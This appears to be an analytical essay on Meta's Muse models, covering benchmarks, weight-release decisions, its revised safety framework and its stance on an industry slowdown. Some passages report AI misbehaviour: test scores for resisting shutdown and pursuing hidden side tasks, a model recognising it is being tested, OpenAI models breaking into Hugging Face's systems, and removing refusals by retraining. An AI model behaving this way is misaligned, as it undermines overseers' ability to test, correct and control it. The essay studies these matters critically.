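The two rows for Muse Wonder describe different models on different versions of the index, so they don't contradict each other. Muse Wonder is the weaker of the two models, and at launch it was the only one Meta offered to outside developers. The harder version of the index also relies more on private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) said when announcing it that 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. This makes it harder for any company to prepare for the test, which is useful after the Llama 4 episode.

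The Vals index, which weights four kinds of work by their share of the US economy, shows where Meta is still behind. These scores are averages of Vals's published results within each kind of work.

| Type of work | Weight | Muse Wonder Full | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52% | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Coding | 37% | 62.8 | 78.2 |
| Law | 8% | 38.4 | 25.6 |
| Tax | 3% | 43.0 | 32.1 |

Muse Wonder Full came tenth overall, and Meta came fourth among the companies, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the model had matched Fable 5.2 at coding, it would have come first by a fraction of a point. Vals's results also support one of Meta's claims. On Vals's version of the legal test that Meta said it had won, Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3%, far ahead of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Meta's comparison that have a Vals result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Meta's comparison left out,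 scored 27.1%.

Meta's claim to have reached the frontier with Muse Wonder Full is fair only if the frontier means the leading group of models rather than the single best one. Even then, coding is a big exception, because agents do much of their work by writing code. Meta is still much closer to the frontier than it was in April 2025, and whether it is a trailing developer is now debatable, as it was in July 2024.

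### Why keep the weights private?

Meta's launch post for Muse Spark gave no reason for closing the model. The only explanation Zuckerberg had offered beforehand was safety, in the July 2025 letter. If safety was the reason, Meta should have been able to say what people might do with Muse Spark's weights that they couldn't do with its competitors' open models, but it didn't.

Zuckerberg also kept arguing for openness. On launch day he wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. In August he wrote in an essay that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). In September he told the journalist Alex Heath that leaving powerful AI to a few organisations is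 itself dangerous, and that people can keep each other in check if more of them have it. These statements make safety a less convincing reason for closing Muse Spark, though someone with these views could still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

Safety is a much better reason for closing Muse Wonder Full. In the model card, Meta says it can't rule out that without safeguards the model would reach the company's high-risk level for chemical and biological threats, and anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards.

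The argument that Meta closed its best models to protect revenue rests on its actions. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models. That stopped being true in July 2026, when Meta began selling developers access to a closed model of its own, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. These prices are low: Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about a third as much per task as GPT-5.4, which had the same score. If Meta published the weights, other companies could run the model and charge even less.

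Meta also sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Huxiu's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), a Chinese account of the Heath interview, reports that Meta may eventually take a small fee when Muse buys something for a user. A competitor with the weights could offer a similar assistant and collect subscriptions and fees itself, although it would still need to build everything around the model.

Zuckerberg had more or less predicted this in 2024, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that open release would be a harder decision if the model ever became most of the product. In his October 2026 *Cheeky Pint* interview, which includes a segment the podcast titled "Why the model is the product", he said Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents.

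Subscriptions can't pay for all this yet. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people had used Muse. If 10 million people each paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. Most of them probably use the free version. Some of the spending also supports Meta's advertising business, so Muse doesn't have to cover it all. But spending this much gives Meta a reason to keep any source of income it might need later.

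There is less evidence that Meta closed its best models for fear of copying. Nolan gives this as a general reason why most AI companies keep their models private, not as Meta's reason. Competitors did use Llama. DeepSeek, for example, published a 70-billion-parameter model that it made by training a Llama model on answers from R1. But Zuckerberg knew in 2024 that other companies were copying Llama's design, and he still published the next version.

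By 2026, Meta had more to lose from copying because its new training methods were much more efficient. But a model's weights show its design without including the training data or instructions for repeating the training. Meta could therefore have published Muse Spark's weights and kept most of its training process secret.

Llama 4's failure explains why Meta formed a new team better than it explains why Meta closed its weights, since a new team could also have built an open-weight model. But the failure did weaken the case for openness, which depended on developers standardising on Llama. By 2026 developers could choose from several strong Chinese models, so Meta had fewer Llama developers to lose by closing its own.

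Revenue is the best-supported explanation for why Meta closed Muse Spark. Meta started charging for access within three months, and Zuckerberg had said he might close the weights if the model became the product. Llama 4 made the decision easier. Safety may have been a sincere concern from the beginning, but Meta didn't publish evidence that would justify closing a model on safety grounds until Muse Wonder Full.

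### Did closing help Meta catch up?

Keeping the weights private can't have made Muse Spark a better model, because Meta had already finished training it. Planning to keep them private might have helped, since a company may spend more on a model it expects to sell. But at about the same time, Meta also hired new researchers, rebuilt its training system and greatly increased its spending on computers, so nobody can work out how much the plan contributed.

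Other developers got as close to the leading models as Meta did while still releasing their models' weights. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed six companies with a model above 50 points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had 51. Two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 51 and 57. By late October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one had grown from 3 points to 12. But Moonshot's newest model, whose weights it had not yet released, scored 46, two points more than Muse Wonder.

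Meta released Llama openly partly to save money. In 2024 Zuckerberg suggested that outsiders working on Llama might find ways to cut Meta's overall AI spending by 10% or 20%. Llama passed a billion downloads, but Meta still fell 12 points behind. Its own researchers then cut the computation needed to match Maverick by more than 90%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the second covers only training, but they suggest that outside work on Llama had left Meta a lot of improvements to find.

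Meta benefited from open software made by other people, and it didn't have to publish a model of its own to do so. Before Muse worked, Zuckerberg tested the idea with OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. He and his colleagues built an early version at home with open-source tools and decided that billions of people would want something like it.

None of this shows that openness caused Llama 4's problems. Zuckerberg blamed how he had organised the team, and Meta had come within a point of the leader in July 2024 with a model that anyone could download. Its mistake was expecting popularity with developers to help it stay close to the leader. When OpenAI found a better way to train models that autumn, Meta needed a reasoning model of its own, and Llama's users couldn't supply one.

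## How did Meta decide which Muse models to open?

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of a small Muse model, Muse Glimmer, and in October those of a much larger one, Muse Spark Open. Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, closed. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that Meta's commitment to open weights had "blurred" over the past year.

Meta is supposed to use its safety framework to decide which models are safe to publish. It rewrote the framework in April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version is dated the day before the first Muse Spark came out.

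### What changed in the framework

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous". That is true of some changes, but others give Meta more freedom.

| Subject | February 2025 (version 1.1) | April 2026 (version 2) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of serious risk | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? | Tighter |
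| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Similar in practice |
| Loss of control | Left out | Included | Tighter |
| Publishing test results | General promise to share information | Preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |
| Approval of a release | Unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Clearer, but not independent |
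| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Also those likely to be riskier than Meta's existing models | Tighter |

Meta says a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in that outcome. This is a much easier standard to meet than "uniquely enable", which a model might fail just because another model could do the same thing. But the change matters less than it seems, because version 1.1 already rated a model high risk if it gave significant uplift. One of the two definitions of critical risk also still uses "uniquely enable". Under the other, a model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through theft of the weights.

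The new framework replaced "stop development" with "develop with mitigations", and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta had weakened its commitment to pause. They were partly right, because Meta dropped the clear default that work halts first. But version 1.1 had also let Meta continue once safeguards lowered a model's risk level, so "stop" always meant "pause until this is fixed", and "do not release" was conditional in the same way. The new table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It doesn't define acceptable, but the text below it requires Meta to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

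Meta also now assigns a model's risk level before adding safeguards and judges the residual risk separately. A company can therefore sell a model with moderate residual risk while telling the public that the same model is high risk without its protections. Knowing the risk without protections is especially useful for an open-weight model.

Under the new definition, a model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a dangerous area, even if competitors have something better. This closes the most important gap in the old definition for a company that is behind. A model also counts if Meta used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, or if it is at least as advanced as an earlier model that Meta found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

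Critics of version 1.1 most often noted that it omitted loss of control. Meta looks for failures in its ability to judge a model's safety before release and to monitor the model at work, rather than listing disasters that an uncontrolled AI might cause. Testing starts with simple checkpoints, such as whether the model can reliably finish software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or whether it can pursue a conflicting side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. A model that reaches a checkpoint gets harder tests.

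### Who decides

Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the lab that builds the Muse models. Either Wang or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, can approve a model. Employee reports that Meta is breaking the framework go to an internal governance team and to the same two people.

Naming the decision-makers is an improvement because outsiders now know whom to blame. But the person with the most to gain from a successful launch also decides whether the model is safe enough to launch. Meta's chief financial officer had warned Wang how badly a failure would hurt the company, and people under such pressure are poor judges of their own products.

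Zuckerberg proposed a partial remedy in August 2026. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which he signed, he wrote that no one person, himself included, should decide how superintelligence is deployed. Meta was therefore giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. This is a real check if the directors have the time and expertise to question the lab's evidence. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, which limits its board's independence from him.

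### The rules for publishing weights

In version 2, Meta says its testers should imagine a competent attacker with whatever access the release would provide. An attacker can send requests to a closed model and try to trick it, but can also keep training a model whose weights are open.

Before publishing weights, Meta must therefore train the model to be better at the relevant dangerous skills, to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities. Testers may also remove its refusals and should give it suitable tools. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss, but Meta had skipped this step for Code World Model. As written, this requirement is the framework's biggest improvement for open-weight models.

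If a model's risk is above moderate before safeguards are applied, Meta also needs evidence that the safeguards work. In Meta's example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse to provide information that could help someone develop biological weapons. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on the safeguards.

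A model can pass even if it answers 20 out of 100 dangerous questions unsafely when asked directly, and 60 when under attack. That standard is lenient for biological weapons, though some of the unsafe answers may be of little use to an attacker. Meta says it may set a stricter standard where the model or the type of release increases the risk.

It's also unclear how the 40% rule applies to open weights, because Meta doesn't say whether its typical set of attacks includes retraining. If the set includes only clever prompts, an open-weight model could pass because of refusal training that a user can remove in an afternoon. If it includes retraining, very few models would pass, judging by the experiments of Hossain and colleagues. The rest of the framework suggests that retraining should count, but a company in a hurry could read the example as covering only prompts.

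Meta also promised to update a model's preparedness report promptly if it changes the model from closed to open.

### What the tests found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long, while Meta covered Llama 4's most serious risks in about one page. The report is also much more candid. In it, Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk for chemical and biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that a public release would materially help with one of its threat scenarios.

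Several layers of safeguards reduced this to moderate or lower. Meta's launch post mentioned filtering the training data, safety training after that, and protections around the model, which included detecting and deterring people who repeatedly tried to misuse it and monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. With all of these in place, Muse Spark refused or answered safely on 98% of the BioTIER questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That score is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how the weights would perform on their own.

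Meta rated the other two areas moderate or lower. In cybersecurity, Muse Spark was safer because it was less capable. It solved 65% of Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93% in Anthropic's own tests. In another test, Muse Spark solved none of the longer attack scenarios.

The loss-of-control result was closer to the limit. Version 2 gives an example limit of 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta set this limit in a document dated the day before the launch, so it probably knew the score when it chose the number. The limit applies only to models that reach certain checkpoints, and Meta presented it as illustrative, but readers have reason to be suspicious of a limit that a company's new model only just meets.

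Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model it had studied.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) shows how quickly a trailing model can become more dangerous. The model's Cybench score rose from 65% to 93% in three months. Meta still rated its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and said it could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk. In one passage, Meta went further and wrote that the model had *shown* cybersecurity capabilities at that level.

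| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Finding and reproducing software flaws (CyberGym) | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| Longer attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| Agentic misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Successful attempts to trick the model (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

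Version 1.1 was also much harder to trick into breaking Meta's content rules. Attempts almost never worked, even without external filters.

Meta again relied partly on protections that do not come with the weights. It began selling access to outside developers with version 1.1, so it adapted its safeguards to that service. These included measures against persistent misuse and analysis of long-term patterns in users' requests. With these safeguards in place, Meta judged the residual risk moderate or lower in every area.

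### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run agents on a powerful but ordinary computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without Llama's naming rules or its limit on large companies, so Meta kept much less control over this model than over Llama.

Unsloth, a company that adapts open-weight models, hosts a copy of the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. According to the card, Meta does not consider Glimmer frontier AI under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated all three areas moderate or lower.

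Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry, its ability to solve laboratory problems, and its performance on the steps where real attackers usually fail. Glimmer did about as well as other models of its size, and worse than Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, on all six knowledge and laboratory tests. Meta concluded that publishing Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible.

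Meta inferred Glimmer's cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings from its being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had been rated moderate or lower before safeguards. The inference is reasonable, since Muse Spark was itself well short of the hacking threshold. It would be stronger if Meta had also tested Glimmer by training it for dangerous skills, as the framework requires before Meta opens a frontier model, but the card describes no such test. The omission is fairly minor because Glimmer is small and many other models already match it.

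### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg published his essay on the day of the Glimmer release. His central claim is that safety depends on a balance of power, because no single AI can be good for everyone when people want different things. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

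He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, defenders would use it to repair their systems. Defenders would also have more computing power than criminals and could get more out of the same model. He says the "most dangerous scenario" for control of AI is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

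The argument works best for harms that defenders can prevent with the same tool, and is weaker for biological weapons. Two lawyers arguing before a judge can both use a model, and a programmer can use one to repair a flaw in software, but giving everyone a model that understands viruses doesn't give everyone a vaccine. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He recommends controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have.

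He then writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy to appropriately mitigate the risk". The essay does not address the fact that Meta could not change weights it had already published.

Meta can also spread AI widely without publishing weights, by giving billions of people a free closed assistant. Most of the essay's promises are about that. Open weights add independence from Meta, which someone who fears concentrated power has good reason to want.

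Zuckerberg promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that a version of Muse Spark would follow in the coming weeks. The release took just over nine weeks.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the model on 15 October, three days after it launched the stronger, closed Muse Wonder. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the open model as version 1.2, the successor to the version Meta had rated in July. Version 1.2 has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token.

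Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on two of Apple's top desktop computers connected to each other. That is expensive for a hobbyist but cheap for a company or a criminal group, so the model's size offers less protection than it might seem to. Retraining the model takes more equipment than running it, but Meta also released software for that, PyTorch, which supports both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

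The model's licence, the Muse Model License, is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Meta says the licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others have to pay or negotiate.

In a brief statement on catastrophic risk, Meta said that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the latest name for its safety framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

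The order is a problem because anyone could download Muse Spark Open's weights before outsiders could check the full evidence that releasing them was safe. In version 2, Meta had promised reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and a short delay in reporting would usually be harmless for a closed model. Meta had the evidence it needed to decide, so waiting for the report would only have delayed the release.

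### How could Muse Spark Open pass?

In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Some of the safeguards that lowered the risk ran on Meta's servers. In October, Meta published the next version for people to run on their own computers. The release post doesn't explain how the risk stayed low enough without the server safeguards.

The simplest explanation is that the extra safety training was enough. Version 1.1 already resisted nearly all attempts to trick it, so Muse Spark Open may refuse dangerous requests very reliably. Meta says its results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". But under the April framework, the safeguards also have to hold up against someone who retrains the model. Public research gives little reason to think refusal training can withstand that, and Meta doesn't say in the post what happened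 when its testers tried to remove the training. If Meta has found a method that survives retraining, it would be an important discovery and worth announcing.

Meta might instead have removed dangerous knowledge from the open version. The post describes only additional training after the main training run, and O'Brien and colleagues found that protections added then withstood much less retraining than those created by filtering the original data. Meta had already filtered the data for the first Muse Spark, but that model was still rated high risk.

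Better tests may have helped Meta judge cybersecurity risk. Meta had said only that it couldn't rule out high risk for version 1.1, which solved nearly all the short hacking challenges but almost none of the long attack scenarios. Under version 2 of its framework, one example of a high-risk result is completing an attack on a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. Meta may have trained version 1.2 for hacking, found that it failed such tests, and reasonably concluded that the risk was moderate.

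This explanation is less convincing for biology. In July, Meta kept the high rating for two of the catastrophic outcomes it assesses: less skilled people obtaining known medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled groups obtaining high-impact ones. To lower those ratings for an updated version of the same model, Meta would need the update to be less capable, or strong new evidence that it had overestimated the earlier version.

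The remaining explanation is that other open-weight models had caught up, so Meta thought this release would add little. Meta had made the same argument for Code World Model and Muse Glimmer. The table lists the biology and chemistry scores that Meta published for Glimmer, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 58.9% | 53.2% |
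| HPCT | 52.3% | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 81.9% | 88.0% |

Muse Spark 1.1 did better than Kimi K3 on four of the six tests, worse on one, and almost the same on the other. Meta could therefore say that its model was roughly comparable to one that people could already download, but not that it was weaker across the board, which it had said of Glimmer. These scores are for version 1.1, and version 1.2 may score differently.

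This explanation also has a problem. In April, Meta compared the first Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the bottlenecks that stop real attackers. The best of them equalled Muse Spark on carrying out an operation (92% each), beat it on biological threats (56% to 50%) and trailed it on chemical threats (53% to 67%). Meta still rated Muse Spark high risk. If the existence of an equally capable open model was enough to make a release acceptable in October, Meta had become more lenient since April.

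Meta may have changed the rules when it renamed the framework. The release post doesn't say whether the thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework are the same as those in version 2, so the word "met" could mean either that a model became safer or that the threshold moved.

Version 2 of the framework would have made the decision hard to justify without new evidence. It presumes that a minor modification of a model has the same risk level and requires "at least equivalent mitigations". If version 1.2 of the model was a minor update of 1.1, publishing its weights would seem to break that rule, because Meta can't monitor or ban people who run the model themselves. A major update would have needed its own assessment.

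My guess is that Meta based the decision on some combination of strong refusals, reassuring results on hacking tests and a comparison with Chinese models, but it most needs to explain the biological risk. The most useful figure would be Muse Spark Open's score on the bottleneck tests after a skilled team has removed its refusals and trained it on relevant biology.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

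The best-documented reason Meta kept Muse Wonder Full closed is that, according to its model card, the model may pose a high chemical and biological risk. But Meta had said much the same about the first two versions of Muse Spark.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Chemical and biological risk before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | High |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed | High |
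| Muse Glimmer | August | Open | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | High not ruled out |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | 15 October | Open | No level in the release post |

Glimmer fits a simple rule of publishing models with moderate risk and keeping the others closed. Muse Spark Open fits this rule only if version 1.2 was less dangerous than version 1.1, or if its new safety training is very hard to remove.

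Muse Wonder Full is more capable than Muse Spark, so publishing it could have given attackers more than they could get from existing open models. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable *US* open-weight model, which suggests it knew that a Chinese open-weight model was more capable. Publishing a model is easier to defend when equally capable open models already exist than when it is close to the best closed models.

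The same decisions also make commercial sense. When Meta gave away version 1.2, it already had the more capable Muse Wonder to sell. A month earlier, when version 1.3 was its newest model, Meta wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Constantin also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties only if they are below the frontier, so Meta wouldn't avoid those duties by opening its best model.

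Meta may be waiting to open a model until open competitors catch up, or until it has something better to sell. Either policy would usually lead it to publish its previous model. The two would lead to different decisions if a Chinese company matched Muse Wonder Full with an open-weight model while it was still Meta's best product.

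## Does Meta's strategy push other developers to hurry?

Meta could make other developers hurry by giving them a head start, by refusing to slow down when its competitors offer to, and by opposing rules that would slow everyone. Only the head start depends on publishing weights, since Meta could have done the other two with closed models.

### What others built on Llama

DeepSeek released two reasoning models based on Llama in January 2025, alongside R1. It fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models on about 800,000 examples prepared using R1. The larger one scored 65.2% on difficult science questions, compared with the 50.5% Meta had reported for the Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek started from.

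That is a big gain, but it came from R1, which DeepSeek had built on its own V3. DeepSeek also gave the same training to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which scored 62.1% at less than half the size of the Llama model. So DeepSeek could have managed without Llama, although it was a convenient base.

Llama had probably helped DeepSeek more a year earlier. DeepSeek wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of its first large language model largely followed LLaMA's, and Alibaba had said something similar about the first Qwen. Copying a working design saves a developer many failed experiments, though the developer still has to pay for training. But Meta had described the design in its research papers, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could have copied most of it without the weights.

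Some of the reuse was unwelcome. The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Its six developers included researchers from institutes under the Chinese army's main research academy. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

It isn't clear which Llama model the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* also mentions Llama 2, but gives a training set of one trillion tokens, which matches the first model. Meta had offered the first model only to approved researchers, so if the team used that one, they may have used the leaked copy.

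ChatBIT's measured gain was modest. It beat the model Vicuna-13B on two automatic scores that compare a model's wording with a reference answer. In one example, it correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. But Vicuna is also a fine-tuned Llama, so the comparison only shows that military training makes a Llama model better at military questions. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone was using it.

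Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, as Meta knew from Llama 2. She had better reason to ask what the researchers had achieved.

The Jamestown Foundation found other military and police projects. Researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that it improved their scores in a simulation by 25 to 31%. The foundation concluded that such work is improving China's defence capabilities, but academic papers and simulations are not enough to show this. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but the foundation was right that Meta could not enforce its ban on military use.

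In all these cases Llama saved somebody time or money, but nobody used it to overtake the leading developers, so this reuse mainly put pressure on others who were also behind.

### Meta refuses to slow down

By 2026, people at the leading companies were saying openly that competition made it hard to slow down. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without giving society time to deliberate (Quartz, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown.

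*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, lists Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, among the signatories. Under the April 2026 framework, whoever holds Yue's post can approve a Muse model for release.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. With help from democratic governments, companies would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would seek agreements with China and other rivals, perhaps including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit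 the brakes* (2026). Amodei's supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

Zuckerberg declined three days later. He wrote in a post that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so by itself (quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). Later that month, he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination" (reported in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026)). He repeated his refusal to the Financial Times in October, when Meta released Muse Wonder.

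Zuckerberg mainly argued that customers will make companies careful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him saying that people won't use agents that "don't do what they ask". He added that Meta had delayed its Muse assistant for several months to make it safe and secure, without calling on anyone else to wait.

The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a product on its own. Customers have good reason to avoid an assistant that might empty their bank account, but much less reason to care about harm to strangers, and a criminal wants a model that does what he asks. Zuckerberg also mentioned legal liability, which is a better answer to that problem, but it is hard to enforce when someone runs downloaded weights in private and nobody can tell which model they used.

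His own essay from August also makes it harder to believe that each lab can choose its own pace. He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind" (Meta). He called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and warned that delaying American releases by a month could put American leadership at risk. If a month matters that much, a lab that finds a problem in its new model will be very reluctant to stop.

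Zuckerberg did support some forms of cooperation. In the essay, he proposed that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair weaknesses in important systems before the models were released. He also wrote that labs should coordinate if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, whereas Amodei wants an agreement in place before any such signs appear.

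A company that is behind also has a selfish reason to refuse a slowdown, which tends to preserve companies' current ranking. In September 2026, Meta was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI and was a month from releasing a much better model. Zuckerberg didn't give Meta's competitive position as a reason, but it would have applied whatever he believed about safety.

### When one refusal is enough

Forlini argued in October that a slowdown is only as effective as its least cooperative developer, so Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. Whether that is true depends on how close Meta is to the leading developers and which kind of danger the slowdown is meant to prevent.

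The numbers in this example are invented. Four leading labs have agreed to slow down, and a fifth has to decide whether to join. If all five slowed down, each would gain 10 points of safety. A lab that was overtaken would lose 6 points. If any of the four goes back to full speed, the others notice and do the same, and they all end up with 0. So each of the four keeps to the agreement as long as doing so leaves it with more than 0 points.

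| The fifth lab | Source of the danger | Safety | Cost of being overtaken | Value of staying slow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Any | 10 | 0 | 10 | Holds |
| Refuses, but is too far behind to catch up or be dangerous | Any | 10 | 0 | 10 | Holds |
| Refuses and is close behind | Whichever lab is fastest | 0 | 6 | −6 | Collapses |
| Refuses and is close behind | All five labs equally | 8 | 6 | 2 | Holds |

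One lab's refusal ruins the agreement if that lab is close and the danger comes from whichever lab is fastest. The assumption that the fastest lab determines the danger fits the fear of an AI that improves itself out of human control, since one such system would be enough. It fits ordinary accidents and misuse less well, because four careful labs out of five would still prevent a lot of harm. Even then, the agreement would collapse if a lab lost more than 8 points by being overtaken.

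The example also assumes that the labs can see what the others are doing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If labs could cheat in secret, the agreement might fail even if Meta signed it. Outside evaluators would make cheating harder, and labs could adopt this part of Amodei's plan without Meta. Anthropic committed to it alone, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

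If the leaders worked at half speed and Meta at full speed, Meta would gain half a month on them every month. Llama 4 Maverick was at least seven months behind in April 2025, so Meta would have needed at least fourteen months to catch up. Muse Spark was about two months behind in April 2026, so Meta would have needed about four months. Meta may no longer be behind in hacking, because Forlini reports that the testing company Vals ranked a Muse Wonder model first on cybersecurity tasks.

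Meta's refusal therefore matters more now because Meta has caught up, with closed models. The refusal would be just as much of a problem for the agreement if Meta had never published any weights. Open weights would add a different problem if someone published a frontier model. An agreement among five labs makes sense while only five can build such models, but anyone with enough chips could continue training a published one.

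There is little evidence yet that Meta has made its competitors hurry. Forlini writes that the success of the Muse assistant compelled OpenAI to unveil a rival, Dots, in September. But OpenAI had probably been working on Dots for much longer than the three weeks between the two announcements, and Muse is a closed product anyway. Competition also didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing some training in the summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That supports Zuckerberg's claim that labs can stop by themselves, although OpenAI did so only after the break-in.

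### Europe's code of practice

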